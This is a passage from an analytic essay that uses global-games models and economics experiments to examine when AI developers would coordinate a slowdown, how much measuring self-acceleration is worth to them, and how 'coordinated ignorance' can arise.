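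A prior with α = 1 is very vague, and a firmer one has much larger effects. θ rises from 0 to 1 as the acceleration factor, measured against an earlier period, rises from 1 to 3. Suppose c is 0.5 and developers share a belief centred on METR's estimate of 1.9 (μ = 0.45), with a standard deviation of a third (α = 9). If each also has private evidence with a precision of 21, about what METR's assessment achieved, θ* is 0.66. At a precision of 43, the most that unlimited work could achieve in the earlier illustration, θ* is 0.56. The shared belief is only 0.05 below the neutral value of 0.5, but it raises the threshold by 0.16 in the first case. The effect is this large because each developer allows for the caution of its rivals, who are allowing for the caution of theirs.

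### When a public number makes slowing self-fulfilling

In this formula, a public signal works like a shared belief. If METR published an estimate for the whole industry, and developers had no earlier opinion, μ would be the published number and α its precision. If that number is precise enough, the formula can have more than one solution.

As θ* rises, the left-hand side of the formula climbs least steeply at θ* = ½, where its slope is √(2π), or about 2.51. The right-hand side is a straight line with slope α/√β. If the line is never steeper than the curve, they cross once. So there is a single equilibrium, whatever c and μ are, as long as

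α/√β ≤ √(2π)

Kuhle (2013) derives this condition in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* and credits it to earlier work by Morris and Shin. The condition depends on the square root of private precision, so when a public number becomes twice as precise, private evidence must become four times as precise to keep the equilibrium unique.

With private evidence at a precision of 21, the condition fails once public precision passes about 11.5. That is a standard deviation of 0.29 on the θ scale, or 0.59 in the acceleration factor, which is not a demanding standard. METR's own estimate, if it applied to every developer, would be precise enough. With μ = 0.45, c = 0.5 and both precisions at 21, θ* can be either 0.03 or 0.99. (There is a third solution in between, but it is unstable, because a small change in what developers expect of each other would move them away from it.)

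In the first equilibrium, a developer slows unless its private evidence puts the acceleration factor below about 0.2, which would mean that progress had almost stopped. In the second, it slows only if its evidence puts the factor above about 4. If the true factor is near 1.9, practically no developer will have evidence that extreme. With the same evidence, then, nearly all developers slow if they expect the others to, and nearly none do otherwise. A joint announcement, or the example of one prominent developer, could then determine whether they slow.

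This only happens when the published factor is near the middle of the scale. With these precisions and c = 0.5, there are two stable equilibria if the factor is between about 1.75 and 2.25. A lower factor leaves only the equilibrium with a very high threshold, and a higher one leaves only the equilibrium with a very low threshold. For there to be a single equilibrium at every published factor, the precision of the private evidence would have to exceed 70.

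Open disagreement could do the same. In Kuhle's model, players start from different beliefs, everyone knows how widely those beliefs are spread, and nobody changes their mind on learning what the others think. If the spread is wide enough, there is a single equilibrium however precise the beliefs are, because few players hold the middling beliefs that make their choice depend on what they expect others to do. In the example above, the spread would need a standard deviation of about 0.33, or 0.67 in the acceleration factor. Researchers already disagree about how to read the same productivity data, so developers could easily disagree this much about what to conclude from a published number.

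A failed attempt to slow down is also public evidence. Angeletos and colleagues model players who can act repeatedly while conditions stay the same. When an attempt fails, all the players learn that conditions were less favourable than success required, and from then on there is always an equilibrium in which nobody tries again. Another attempt becomes possible if players receive much better private evidence and their original shared belief was pessimistic about success. Self-acceleration does change, however, and in an extension of the model where conditions can change, a large enough change makes a new attempt inevitable.

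### When the payoffs depend on self-acceleration

So far, the benefit of a successful slowdown and the cost of a failed one have been the same at every θ. *Information Quality and Crises in Regime-Change Games* (Iachan and Nenov, 2014) proves that, with no shared belief, the effect of the precision of private information depends on which of these two payoffs varies more with θ. If neither varies, as in the baseline, precision has no effect.

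Suppose that a successful slowdown returns θ, after costs, instead of ½, because time to test models is worth more when they are improving quickly. A failed slowdown still loses ½. With perfect private evidence, the threshold θ* is 0.50. It falls to 0.45 with a precision of 21 and to 0.40 with a precision of 4. Poorer evidence makes slowing more attractive because the developer has to allow for θ being far above or far below the threshold. Slowing is very valuable if θ is far above it, but loses only the usual ½ if θ is far below.

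Now suppose that success always returns ½ and failure loses 1 − θ. Poor evidence then exposes the developer to larger losses without the chance of larger gains, so the threshold rises to 0.55 at a precision of 21 and 0.60 at a precision of 4.

The same difference explains why economists had reached opposite conclusions about how poor information affects financial crises. A speculator gains more from a successful attack on a currency when the economy is weaker, but loses a fixed amount if the attack fails, so poor information makes attacks more likely. In a standard model of bank runs, the payoff when the bank survives varies instead, so poor information makes runs less likely.

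AI developers look more like the speculators, because the benefit of a joint slowdown probably grows with self-acceleration. The harm from a failed slowdown may grow too, since rivals that carry on would pull ahead faster. Iachan and Nenov rule out this second pattern by assuming that a state which favours acting never makes acting less rewarding, but the same reasoning suggests that the pattern would push the threshold in the same direction. Poor evidence gives more weight to states far below the threshold, where a failed slowdown would do little harm. Both patterns therefore imply that better private evidence makes slowing somewhat harder. Among complacent developers, the effect of the shared belief works in the opposite direction, and which effect is larger depends on how firm that belief is and how steeply the payoffs change.

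### Experiments with public and private information

All of this assumes that developers reason as the theory requires. The best-known test is an experiment reported in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004). An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2002), describes 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona with 15 participants each, 345 students in all.

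Each student chose repeatedly between a safe option, which paid 20 or 50 points, and a risky one, which paid Y points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer people had to choose the risky option for it to pay. When Y was 40, the risky option needed 10 of the 15 students in most sessions and 6 in the easier ones. In some sessions everyone saw Y, and in the others each student saw a private number within 10 points of it. Students made 80 choices at each safe payoff and learned after every ten how many others had chosen the risky option.

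The risky option corresponds to slowing, and Y to θ. The table gives the average value of Y above which students took the risk. If they had coordinated perfectly on the best joint outcome, this threshold would have equaled the safe payoff.

| Safe payoff and difficulty | Public: predicted | Public: observed | Private: predicted | Private: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, easier | 33.3 | 26.3 | 32.4 | 29.8 |
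| 20, harder | 44.0 | 37.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 |
| 50, easier | 60.0 | 53.0 | 61.0 | 55.2 |
| 50, harder | 64.0 | 52.6 | 66.0 | 57.0 |

The prediction for public information is the global-game solution as private noise vanishes, since the game itself has two equilibria when everyone sees Y.

As the theory predicts, about 92 percent of students' strategies were consistent with a sensible cutoff, and the cutoffs rose when the safe payoff was higher or when success needed more people. But in most cases, students took the risk sooner than predicted. This is encouraging for a slowdown because it means people can coordinate in states where the theory predicts they will fail.

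The theory was less accurate about the effect of information. It predicted that moving from public to private evidence would lower the cutoff slightly when the safe payoff was 20 and raise it slightly when it was 50, but the cutoff rose in all four cases. The state at which the risky option began to succeed was about 2.5 points lower with public information, a small but statistically significant difference. Public information did not make outcomes erratic, even though it allows two equilibria. In 24 of 26 sets of rounds with public information, the values of Y at which the risky option succeeded did not overlap with those at which it failed, compared with only 9 of 24 sets with private information.

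So a public measure of self-acceleration might help developers slow down a little sooner, and the danger of self-fulfilling outcomes may be smaller in practice than the formula implies. But no student saw both a public and a private number, so the experiment did not test the condition on α/√β. Students also had dozens of chances to learn what their group would do, whereas a developer could permanently lose its position after one failed slowdown. Even with that practice, no group settled on taking the risk when more than 12 of its 15 members had to join.

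Higher stakes also seem to make people more cautious. In *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, Heinemann reports two extra sessions in which one choice from each half paid a euro per point, so a single decision could be worth more than €50. In the harder version with a safe payoff of 20, the average cutoff was 47 with public information and 57 with private information, compared with 38 and 42 at ordinary stakes. There was only one session of each kind, so the result is only suggestive. But if it holds for companies with billions of dollars at risk, they would be slower to act than the students were, and private evidence would hold them back more.

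### Experiments on uncertain tipping points

Developers may also be unsure how much restraint would be enough. Climate negotiators have the same problem, which Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 each and 10 more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but everyone in the group lost €15 if it bought too few. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

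When groups needed exactly 150 chips to avoid the loss, 8 of 10 avoided it. When the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all 10 did. But when the number of chips needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no group bought enough to be safe, and average purchases fell from 151 to 77. Students proposed higher targets than before, but 82 percent then bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. Suppose the other students are buying their share of the highest number of chips that might be needed. Each additional expensive chip has a net cost to a student of €0.95, because it returns €0.05. If the uncertain range is R chips wide, that chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/R, so it is worth buying only if 15/R is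 at least 0.95. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips, but the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the range is wider.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

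The break comes where the theory puts it, between ranges of 10 and 20 chips. (The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they may come from the same groups.)

This suggests that AI developers might cooperate much more if they knew how much slowing is needed, but that knowing how bad uncontrolled self-acceleration would be might make little difference. An acceleration factor does not directly measure either one. A company could know that its models are improving exactly twice as fast as before and still not know whether cutting that pace by a tenth would be enough. A modest improvement in the evidence may also have no visible effect if it leaves developers on the wrong side of the dividing line.

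The experiment is not a global game, because the students had no private evidence and all faced the same uncertainty. It also doesn't show that AI developers need knowledge as exact as "145 to 155". The dividing line is proportional to the size of the loss, so if each student had stood to lose €150, the theory would have allowed for cooperation with a range about 158 chips wide. Developers who feared a catastrophe enough could therefore cooperate despite very poor evidence.

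Better evidence may also arrive after a race has begun. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played a similar game over ten rounds, in groups of six. Most groups at first knew only that they had to contribute between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of these groups learned that the amount was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range raised contributions significantly. Judged against the midpoint of $120, 30 percent of groups succeeded when they learned nothing new, 40 percent when they learned the wider range, 70 percent when they learned the narrower range, and 90 percent when they knew the amount from the start. With ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30 and 70 percent could be due to chance.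 Only two of the ten groups that learned the narrower range contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed success, although it would have cost each player only $2 more than an equal share of $120.

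## What a measurement is worth to one developer

A developer partly controls how precise its evidence is, because it decides how many people and how much computing power to devote to gathering it. In this setting, a measurement is worth those resources only if it leads to better decisions. The *value of information* is the payoff a developer can expect if it decides after seeing the result, minus the payoff it can expect if it decides without seeing it.

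In the baseline model there are two possible errors. A developer can slow when the slowdown fails, which loses c, or continue when the slowdown takes hold, which gives up 1 − c. With perfect evidence it would make neither. Its expected payoff is therefore

(1 − c)·P(the slowdown takes hold) − c·P(it slows but the slowdown fails) − (1 − c)·P(it continues but the slowdown takes hold)

where P stands for probability. One small developer cannot affect whether the slowdown takes hold, so measuring changes only the last two terms. The value of a measurement is the amount by which it reduces the expected cost of the two errors.

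### Results that would not change the decision

Suppose c = 0.5 and a developer thinks a slowdown has a 40 percent chance of succeeding. Without more evidence, the developer continues, and its expected loss from error is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Suppose it can first run a test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. A positive result raises the chance of success to 73 percent, so the developer slows down, while a negative result lowers it to 14 percent, so the developer continues. With the test, it slows down by mistake 12 percent of the time and continues by mistake 8 percent of the time, for an expected loss of (0.12 × 0.5) + (0.08 × 0.5) = 0.10. The test is worth the 0.10 reduction in expected loss, or a tenth of the benefit of a successful slowdown.

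If the developer initially puts the chance at only 10 percent, the same test is worth nothing. A positive result would raise its estimate to 31 percent, still below 50 percent, so the developer would continue whatever the test showed. The test would have to be right more than 90 percent of the time to affect the decision. Similarly, a company could learn that self-acceleration is far stronger than it had thought and still be sure that too few rivals would join a slowdown. Unless the company had some other use for the number, the measurement would be worth nothing to it.

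When errors follow a normal distribution, every measurement has some value, because an extreme enough result would change any decision. But the value falls quickly as the decision becomes more obvious. With c = 0.5, a prior belief about θ with a standard deviation of a third, and a measurement with a precision of 21 (roughly that of METR's assessment), the measurement is worth 0.158 if the developer expects θ to be exactly at the slowing threshold. The value falls to 0.027 if the developer expects θ to be one standard deviation from the threshold, on either side, and to 0.0015 at two standard deviations.

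If a successful slowdown is worth $100 million to the developer, these values are about $16 million, $2.7 million and $150,000. Half a person-year of staff time, costing $250,000, is far less than the measurement is worth in the first two cases and more than it is worth in the third. So the cost of staff should rarely deter a developer that is seriously considering slowing, but a developer that has ruled out slowing has little reason to spend that much.

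Szkup and Trevino, in *Information Acquisition in Global Games of Regime Change* (2015), derived a general formula for investors who face the same payoffs as developers in the baseline. The investors share a belief with mean μ and precision α, pay for a private signal of precision β, and then decide whether to invest. In the notation used for developers, a little more precision is worth

√α·φ(√α·(μ − θ*))·φ(√β·(k − θ*)) / (2√β·(α + β))

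per unit, where k is the cutoff and φ is the height of the bell curve, which is greatest at zero. Extra precision is therefore worth most when the expected state and the cutoff are both close to the threshold. A developer in that position is about equally likely to make either error. If the cutoff is far above the threshold, the developer is already avoiding the error it fears more, and better evidence adds little. Because β also appears in the denominator, each further unit of precision is worth less than the last.

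### Private gains and joint gains

A successful slowdown may also benefit developers that did not take part, for instance by lowering the risk of a catastrophe. If every developer receives this benefit, G, when a slowdown takes hold, then a successful slowdown returns 1 − c + G to a developer that slows and G to one that continues. The difference is still 1 − c, so G, however large, does not affect whether a developer slows or how much evidence is worth to it.

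If all developers improve their evidence together, however, the slowing threshold moves. Suppose it falls slightly. There are then some states just below the old threshold in which a slowdown used to fail and now succeeds. In those states a share 1 − θ* of developers were already slowing, and each of them gains 1. Everyone gains G. For each unit of precision, the joint gain per developer exceeds the private gain by

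−(change in θ*)·f(θ*)·(1 − θ* + G)

where f(θ*) is the probability density of the state at the threshold. If better evidence lowers θ*, this is positive and developers buy too little precision. If better evidence raises θ*, it is negative and they buy too much. Szkup and Trevino prove the result without G, so the public benefit is not what creates the problem, though it can make the problem much larger.

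Suppose, for example, that c = 0.5, α = 9, and developers can raise their private precision from 21 to 43. Complacent developers have a shared belief centred on 0.45, and alarmed developers have one centred on 0.55.

| | Complacent | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing threshold, before and after all improve | 0.66, 0.56 | 0.34, 0.44 |
| Chance that a slowdown takes hold, before and after | 26%, 37% | 74%, 63% |
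| Gain to one developer that improves alone | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gain to each if all improve, with G = 0 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Gain to each if all improve, with G = 1 | 0.17 | −0.15 |

If the improvement costs 0.05, no complacent developer will buy it, although they would all be better off if everyone did. If it costs 0.01, every alarmed developer will buy it, and they will all end up worse off. They would be worse off even if it were free, because better evidence makes each developer less willing to rely on the shared alarm that had made slowing down easy.

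AI developers are probably closer to the complacent case. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier", and the chief executives who said they would pause if everyone did, seemed to expect that an attempt to slow down would fail under current conditions. This inference is weak because a developer could expect failure for reasons unrelated to θ. When the benefit of slowing grows with self-acceleration, better evidence can also raise the threshold, which would reduce or even reverse the underinvestment.

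A developer that is one of only five can change the outcome by itself, so it has to take some of G into account. It would then value evidence partly for the common benefit, but would still ignore the benefit to the other four and to everyone outside the industry.

### Wanting to know what rivals know

What a developer will pay for evidence may also depend on how much its rivals know. Hellwig and Veldkamp (2008), in *Knowing What Others Know*, study players who choose their actions by degrees, as a developer might choose how much to slow instead of whether to slow at all. Each player wants its action to be as close as possible to a target:

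target = (1 − r)·s + r·(the average action)

Here s is the unknown state, and r, which is always below 1, measures how much a player wants to match the others. Actions are strategic complements if r is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

The main result is that players who want to do what others do also want to know what others know, while players who want to be different want information that others lack. When the others are well informed, their average action follows the state closely. If r is positive, the two parts of the target then move together, so the target varies more and a player loses more by not knowing the state. This happens even if every player does its own research and sees nobody else's results.

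*Information Choice Technologies* (Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp, 2012) includes a simple case that shows how large the effect can be. Each player can pay to learn the state s exactly or learn nothing. If nobody else knows s, the average action does not depend on it, and a player who learns nothing expects to lose (1 − r)² times the variance of s. If everyone else knows s, the expected loss is the full variance. With r = 0.5, knowing s is therefore worth four times as much when everyone else knows it as when nobody else does. With r = −1, it is worth a quarter as much.

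The effect is weaker in the baseline model, where slowing is an all-or-nothing choice. There, the precision of rivals' evidence matters to a developer only because it moves the threshold θ*. In the complacent example above, a developer gains 0.018 by raising its own precision from 21 to 43 if its rivals stay at 21, and 0.022 if they have all moved to 43, an increase of only about a fifth. The gain is larger in the second case because the threshold is closer to the state the developer expects, so its decision is less obvious and evidence is more useful.

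Better-informed rivals can also make a developer's evidence less valuable. Szkup and Trevino found that this can happen for a range of shared beliefs when c is not ½. For c = 0.8, α = 1 and a minimum private precision of 4, the range runs from 0.8 to about 1.18. In this example, a developer with poor evidence whose rivals have good evidence mainly worries about slowing in vain, because it would lose 0.8 by doing so. If its rivals' evidence improves further, they rely less on the shared optimism and the threshold rises. A slowdown is then less likely to succeed, so the developer leans further towards continuing, and another measurement is less likely to change its mind. However, better-informed rivals never make evidence less valuable at every level of precision, and when c = ½ they always make it more valuable.

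These results depend on conditions that keep the equilibrium unique. Even the least precise signal available must meet the earlier condition for a single slowing threshold. A stricter minimum precision also ensures that players can buy only one level of precision in equilibrium, and that they all buy it. Szkup and Trevino also assume that the first tiny improvement in precision costs nothing, so everybody buys some, which rules out an outcome in which nobody measures. The assumption does not fit AI developers very well, because an assessment like METR's requires interviews, data access and security arrangements before it produces anything.

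Developers could also try to find out directly what their rivals have learned. Denti (2016) lets players choose how closely their signals are related to each other's, and finds that players in coordination games have a strong incentive to learn what others know. This incentive weakens as players become more numerous and smaller. Since the AI industry has a few large developers, a company might reasonably spend part of its measurement budget on working out its competitors' internal figures.

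Published evidence can either lower or raise the value of private measurement. Szkup and Trevino show that, when c = ½, a more precise public estimate leads developers to spend less on their own measurements only if the shared belief is far enough from ½. Near ½, a more precise shared belief makes private evidence more valuable, because the true state is then more likely to be close to the threshold, where mistakes are common.

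Suppose each developer has a private precision of 21 and the shared belief is centred on METR's estimate (θ = 0.45). If the precision of the shared belief rises from 1 to 4, a small increase in private precision becomes about 74 percent more valuable. If the shared precision then rises from 4 to 9, that value falls slightly. So a first rough estimate for the whole industry could encourage developers to measure for themselves, but a much firmer one could begin to discourage them.

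### When one developer starts with better evidence

So far we have assumed that all developers start with the same belief and buy evidence at the same time. In reality, one company may already have an outside assessment while another is still deciding whether to commission one. Liao and Szkup (2026), in *Coordination with sequential information acquisition*, study a game in which each player sees a free private signal and then decides whether to buy a second one. Players buy the second signal only if the first doesn't clearly favour one action, because then the second might change their decision.

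If the players start with no shared belief, the threshold does not depend on the cost, precision or number of extra signals available. At the threshold, the second signal leads some players who would have acted to hold back and exactly as many others to act, so the total number who act does not change. In other states the two groups differ in size, so cheaper signals still lead to fewer mistakes.

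The result also holds if some groups of players have better evidence than others or can get it more easily. With the payoffs of the baseline model, the slowing threshold is then the average of what each group stands to lose (c), weighted by group size. If a third of the industry has c = 0.8 and the rest has c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.6, whichever group is better informed. So if leading developers measure carefully and the others don't, the leaders will make better decisions for themselves, but slowing won't become any easier for the industry.

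The result does not cover a single company large enough to affect the outcome, because it assumes that each group consists of many small players. It also fails when players start with a shared, informative belief. In that case, the chance to buy more evidence lowers the threshold for complacent players and raises it for alarmed ones, as before. Liao and Szkup consider the result a good approximation when the shared belief is vague compared with the private evidence.

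They also find that, to make the threshold as low as possible, extra evidence should go only to developers who would not slow down on their first signal. When developers choose for themselves, too many of those inclined to slow down seek a second signal, and too few of those inclined to continue do. If c = 0.5 and the two signals are equally precise, half the developers at the threshold would continue on their first signal. If only they receive a second one, a quarter of them change their minds, so 62.5 percent of developers slow down instead of 50 percent, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.375. With an unlimited supply of signals, the threshold would fall to the lowest state at which a slowdown can succeed.

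This would be very hard to arrange, because somebody would have to know what each developer privately believes. It would also fail to correct the mistakes of developers that are about to slow down in vain. Subsidising measurement would be more practical, but Liao and Szkup prove that no subsidy based only on observable behaviour changes the threshold. This follows from the same cancellation, so it also depends on developers having no shared belief. Cheaper measurement should still help among complacent developers.

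### An experiment in which people bought precision

Szkup and Trevino tested the theory in *Costly information acquisition in a speculative attack*, with 292 students in 15 sessions at New York University. The students played in fixed pairs for 50 rounds. In the main sessions, 84 of them paid for the precision of their own signals. The others took part in comparison sessions.

In each round, the computer drew a state θ from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. Each student chose between a safe action, which paid nothing, and a risky one, which paid θ − 18 tokens if it succeeded and lost 18 tokens if it failed. The risky action always failed when θ was below 0, succeeded only if both students took it when θ was between 0 and 100, and needed only one student when θ was above 100. A perfectly coordinated pair would both have taken the risk whenever θ was above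 18.

Before choosing, each student privately bought a signal of θ from a menu of six. The errors had standard deviations ranging from 1, for the most precise signal, which cost 6 tokens, to 20, for the least precise, which cost 1 token. In the predicted equilibrium, both students buy a signal with a standard deviation of 10, for 2 tokens, and take the risk if the signal exceeds 28.31. The students were in the position of alarmed developers because the prior mean of 50 is high compared with the cost of 18. In theory, better evidence should therefore make them more cautious.

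In the last 25 rounds, students chose the predicted precision 37 percent of the time, more often than any other. But precision affected behaviour in nearly the opposite way to what was predicted. The table covers pairs in which both students settled on similar precision. In some sessions students chose an action after seeing their signal, and in others they stated a cutoff in advance. Success rates are for states between 0 and 100.

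| Precision the pair bought | Predicted cutoff | Cutoff, direct choice | Cutoff, stated in advance | Success rate, direct choice | Success rate, stated in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34–35 | 25 | 20 | 62% | 92% |
| Medium | 28–32 | 28 | 38 | 51% | 66% |
| Low | 19–23 | 51 | 32 | 15% | 62% |

The theory predicts that the cutoff approaches 36 as signals become perfectly precise, but students with precise signals moved towards the efficient cutoff of 18. In a session where everyone saw θ exactly, 77 percent used a cutoff of exactly 18. In the direct-choice sessions, students who bought high precision earned 32.9 tokens per round, slightly more than the 31.1 they would have earned in equilibrium, despite paying more for their signals. Those who bought low precision earned only 18.1, compared with 33.6 in equilibrium.

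The figures for high and low precision come from very few people. In the direct-choice sessions, the success rate is based on 29 rounds for high-precision pairs and 34 for low-precision pairs. A pair would typically have had about 17 such rounds in the second half of the experiment, so each figure probably describes only about two pairs. The pattern is also less consistent in the sessions with stated cutoffs, where students with low precision were less cautious than those with medium precision.

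A more serious problem is that students chose how precise their signals were, so those who bought precise ones may have been different to begin with. Szkup and Trevino argue in *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, which replaces the first paper, that this was part of the explanation. About a third of the students bought more precision than predicted, a third bought the predicted amount and a third bought less, usually from the early rounds onwards. Students who were keener to take the risk may also have cared more about getting it right. If AI developers are similar, a company that measures carefully and then slows may have done both because it already took the danger seriously.

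Self-selection cannot be the whole explanation, because students with the best signals were again the most willing to take the risk when the experimenters assigned signals at no cost. Average cutoffs in that case were 27 with high precision, 40 with medium and 36 with low. Szkup and Trevino report the same reversal in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* and suggest that how people perceive uncertainty about the other player depends partly on sentiment.

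This result weakens the argument that AI developers might measure too much. That argument holds only if good evidence makes alarmed developers more reluctant to slow down, but the students, who were in the corresponding position, became more willing to take the risk. It would be unwise to rely heavily on this result, since the students could practise with the same partner for 50 rounds and lost only a few tokens when they failed.

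People may also buy more evidence than the theory predicts. Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, found that participants persistently bought too much information, whether they were deciding alone or their payoff depended on someone else. This habit would partly offset each buyer's tendency to ignore the benefits to others. But the participants spent small sums on a simple signal, and a company must also consider what measuring might reveal to its rivals.

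## When every developer stays ignorant because the others do

If no rival is measuring self-acceleration, few rivals are likely to slow down, so a developer that did measure it could do little with the result. Each developer may then decide not to measure because the others don't. This equilibrium, *coordinated ignorance*, can arise without any agreement between the developers.

Coordinated ignorance is easy to confuse with other reasons for measuring little. Collusion requires an agreement, which a member can often gain by secretly breaking. Coordinated ignorance needs no agreement, and a developer that measured in secret would only waste its money. A free-rider also saves its money, but because it expects to learn from somebody else's results. A sceptic measures little because it believes self-acceleration is too weak to matter, whatever its rivals do. These developers would react differently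 if several large rivals started to measure. Those in coordinated ignorance would have a reason to start too, while free-riders would wait for the results and sceptics would carry on as before.

### A worked example

This version of the baseline model replaces the free signals with a choice. Before deciding whether to slow, each developer can either pay K for a nearly exact measurement of θ or learn nothing more about it. Rivals cannot see which it chose. All developers start with the same belief, that θ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value of c is 0.5, and as before, the numbers are illustrations.

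A developer that hasn't measured continues, because on this belief a slowdown is more likely to fail than to succeed. Only developers that measure will ever slow. Let m be their share of the industry. A developer whose result is exactly at the cutoff thinks that the fraction of other measurers with higher results is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The slowdown needs a share 1 − θ* of all developers, or (1 − θ*)/m of those that measured, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − θ*)/m. This must equal c, which gives

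θ* = 1 − m(1 − c)

If every developer measures, θ* = c, as in the baseline. If none do, θ* = 1, the point at which outside pressure is enough without any developers.

If a developer knows θ, it slows down whenever θ is at least θ*, which gains it 1 − c. Without the measurement, it continues and gets 0, so the measurement is worth (1 − c)·P(θ ≥ θ*).

| Share of developers that measure | Slowing threshold θ* | Chance that a slowdown takes hold | Value of a measurement |
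|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 16% | 0.079 |
| 25% | 0.875 | 19% | 0.095 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 23% | 0.113 |
| 75% | 0.625 | 27% | 0.133 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 31% | 0.154 |

If K is below 0.079, every developer measures regardless of what the others do, and if it is above 0.154, none does. In between, there are two stable outcomes, one where every developer measures and one where none does. Suppose measuring costs K = 0.11. It is worth only 0.079 to a developer when nobody else measures, so the developer doesn't measure, but it is worth 0.154 when everybody else does, so the developer measures too. The *tipping share*, at which a measurement is worth exactly K, is about 46 percent. If fewer developers than that are measuring, those that measure would do better to stop, and if more are, the rest would do better to start.

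All the developers prefer that everyone measures, since each then gains 0.044 after paying for the measurement and otherwise gains nothing. The 16 percent in the first row is the chance that outside pressure would be strong enough to make a slowdown hold, but no developer would know this, so none would slow down.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The cost, K, has to be large for this to happen. If a successful slowdown is worth $100 million to a developer, K must lie between about $7.9 million and $15.4 million. Half a person-year of staff time, at $250,000, is far less. The rest would have to come from research lost during trials without AI, or from the risk of giving away secrets. If the slowdown is worth $1 billion, K must be ten times as high. A smaller cost is enough when developers have lower expectations. If they expect θ to be −1 instead of 0, the range for a slowdown worth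 $100 million falls to between $1.1 million and $3.3 million.

No real measurement is nearly exact, either. With one about as precise as METR's assessment of Anthropic, there are two stable outcomes when K is between roughly 0.06 and 0.12. Having only a few developers shifts this range in the opposite direction from imprecision. If there are five of equal size, one that measures and slows alone is a fifth of the industry, so a nearly exact measurement is worth 0.106 to it even if no other developer has one, and 0.172 if they all do. At K = 0.11, the outcome in which every developer stays ignorant would be only just stable.

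The most important assumption is that a developer learns nothing unless it buys the measurement. Suppose instead that each developer gets a rough private signal for free and decides, before seeing it, whether to also buy the nearly exact measurement.

| Standard deviation of the free signal's error | Value of measuring if nobody else does | Value if everybody else does |
|---|---|---|
| No free signal | 0.079 | 0.154 |
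| 1 | 0.085 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.064 |

An error of 0.5 in θ corresponds to 1.0 in the acceleration factor, so even a very poor estimate almost closes the gap. Some developers now slow down without gathering extra evidence, which lowers the threshold and makes each developer's decision depend less on who has measured. If developers share no earlier belief, the trap disappears, because Liao and Szkup's threshold does not depend on the cost of extra evidence.

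Frontier developers know how quickly they have been releasing better models, so they all have some free evidence. This makes pure coordinated ignorance unlikely, but a weaker version can persist if developers share a firm belief. If that belief is centred on METR's estimate (θ = 0.45) with a standard deviation of a third, the two values are still 0.074 and 0.091 when each developer has free private evidence as precise as METR's assessment.

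With the same belief and no free evidence, developers could also all slow without measuring. A slowdown that everyone joins succeeds whenever θ is above 0, which they would consider 91 percent likely. Measuring would help a developer only in the other 9 percent of cases, by keeping it from joining, so it would be worth just 0.044. Everyone continuing without measuring is also stable at any measurement cost above 0.025. At K = 0.11, developers could therefore all slow or all continue without measuring. Ignorance prevents a slowdown only if developers continue by default, as the worked example assumes and as they do now.

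### Why this does not contradict the uniqueness result

Szkup and Trevino's result, that only one level of precision can be an equilibrium, depends on a private signal being free and the first improvement in its precision costing nothing. Neither condition holds in the worked example, where there is no free signal and the cost jumps from 0 to K.

In Szkup and Trevino's model, players can also find evidence more valuable when rivals are better informed, but the effect is too weak to produce several outcomes. The free signal is precise enough that when all rivals raise their precision by one unit, a player raises its own by less than five-sixths of a unit. Several outcomes would be possible only if, at some level of precision, the player raised its own by at least one unit. In the worked example, by contrast, a developer goes from no evidence to nearly perfect evidence as soon as the share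 of developers that measure passes 46 percent.

Such all-or-nothing choices have some theoretical support. Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, study players who secretly buy information before a game in which actions are complements. If each additional unit of spending improves the signal by more than the last, every player buys either the best signal available or the worst. Amir and Lazzati acknowledge that this condition is restrictive. It probably holds for AI developers only at the start, before an assessment has produced anything, because returns diminish after that. So a developer may well choose between no assessment and a serious one, but it has no reason to pursue the most precise assessment possible.

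### When results leak

Amir and Lazzati consider it suitable to assume that players buy information secretly when they cannot communicate or pick up each other's information, and when little time passes between buying information and acting on it. But AI developers publish figures, hire each other's staff and read the same outside assessments. A developer that can learn from its rivals' measurements has less reason to make its own.

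Suppose that a developer that hasn't measured has a chance q of learning the result anyway if all its rivals measure, and a proportionally smaller chance if fewer do. When all its rivals measure, its own measurement is worth (1 − q) × 0.154. With K = 0.11, this is less than the cost once q exceeds 29 percent, so the outcome in which everyone measures is no longer stable. The outcome in which nobody measures remains stable, since there is nothing to leak. Above 49 percent, measurements change from complements to substitutes, because a measurement is worth less when everyone else has one than when nobody does.

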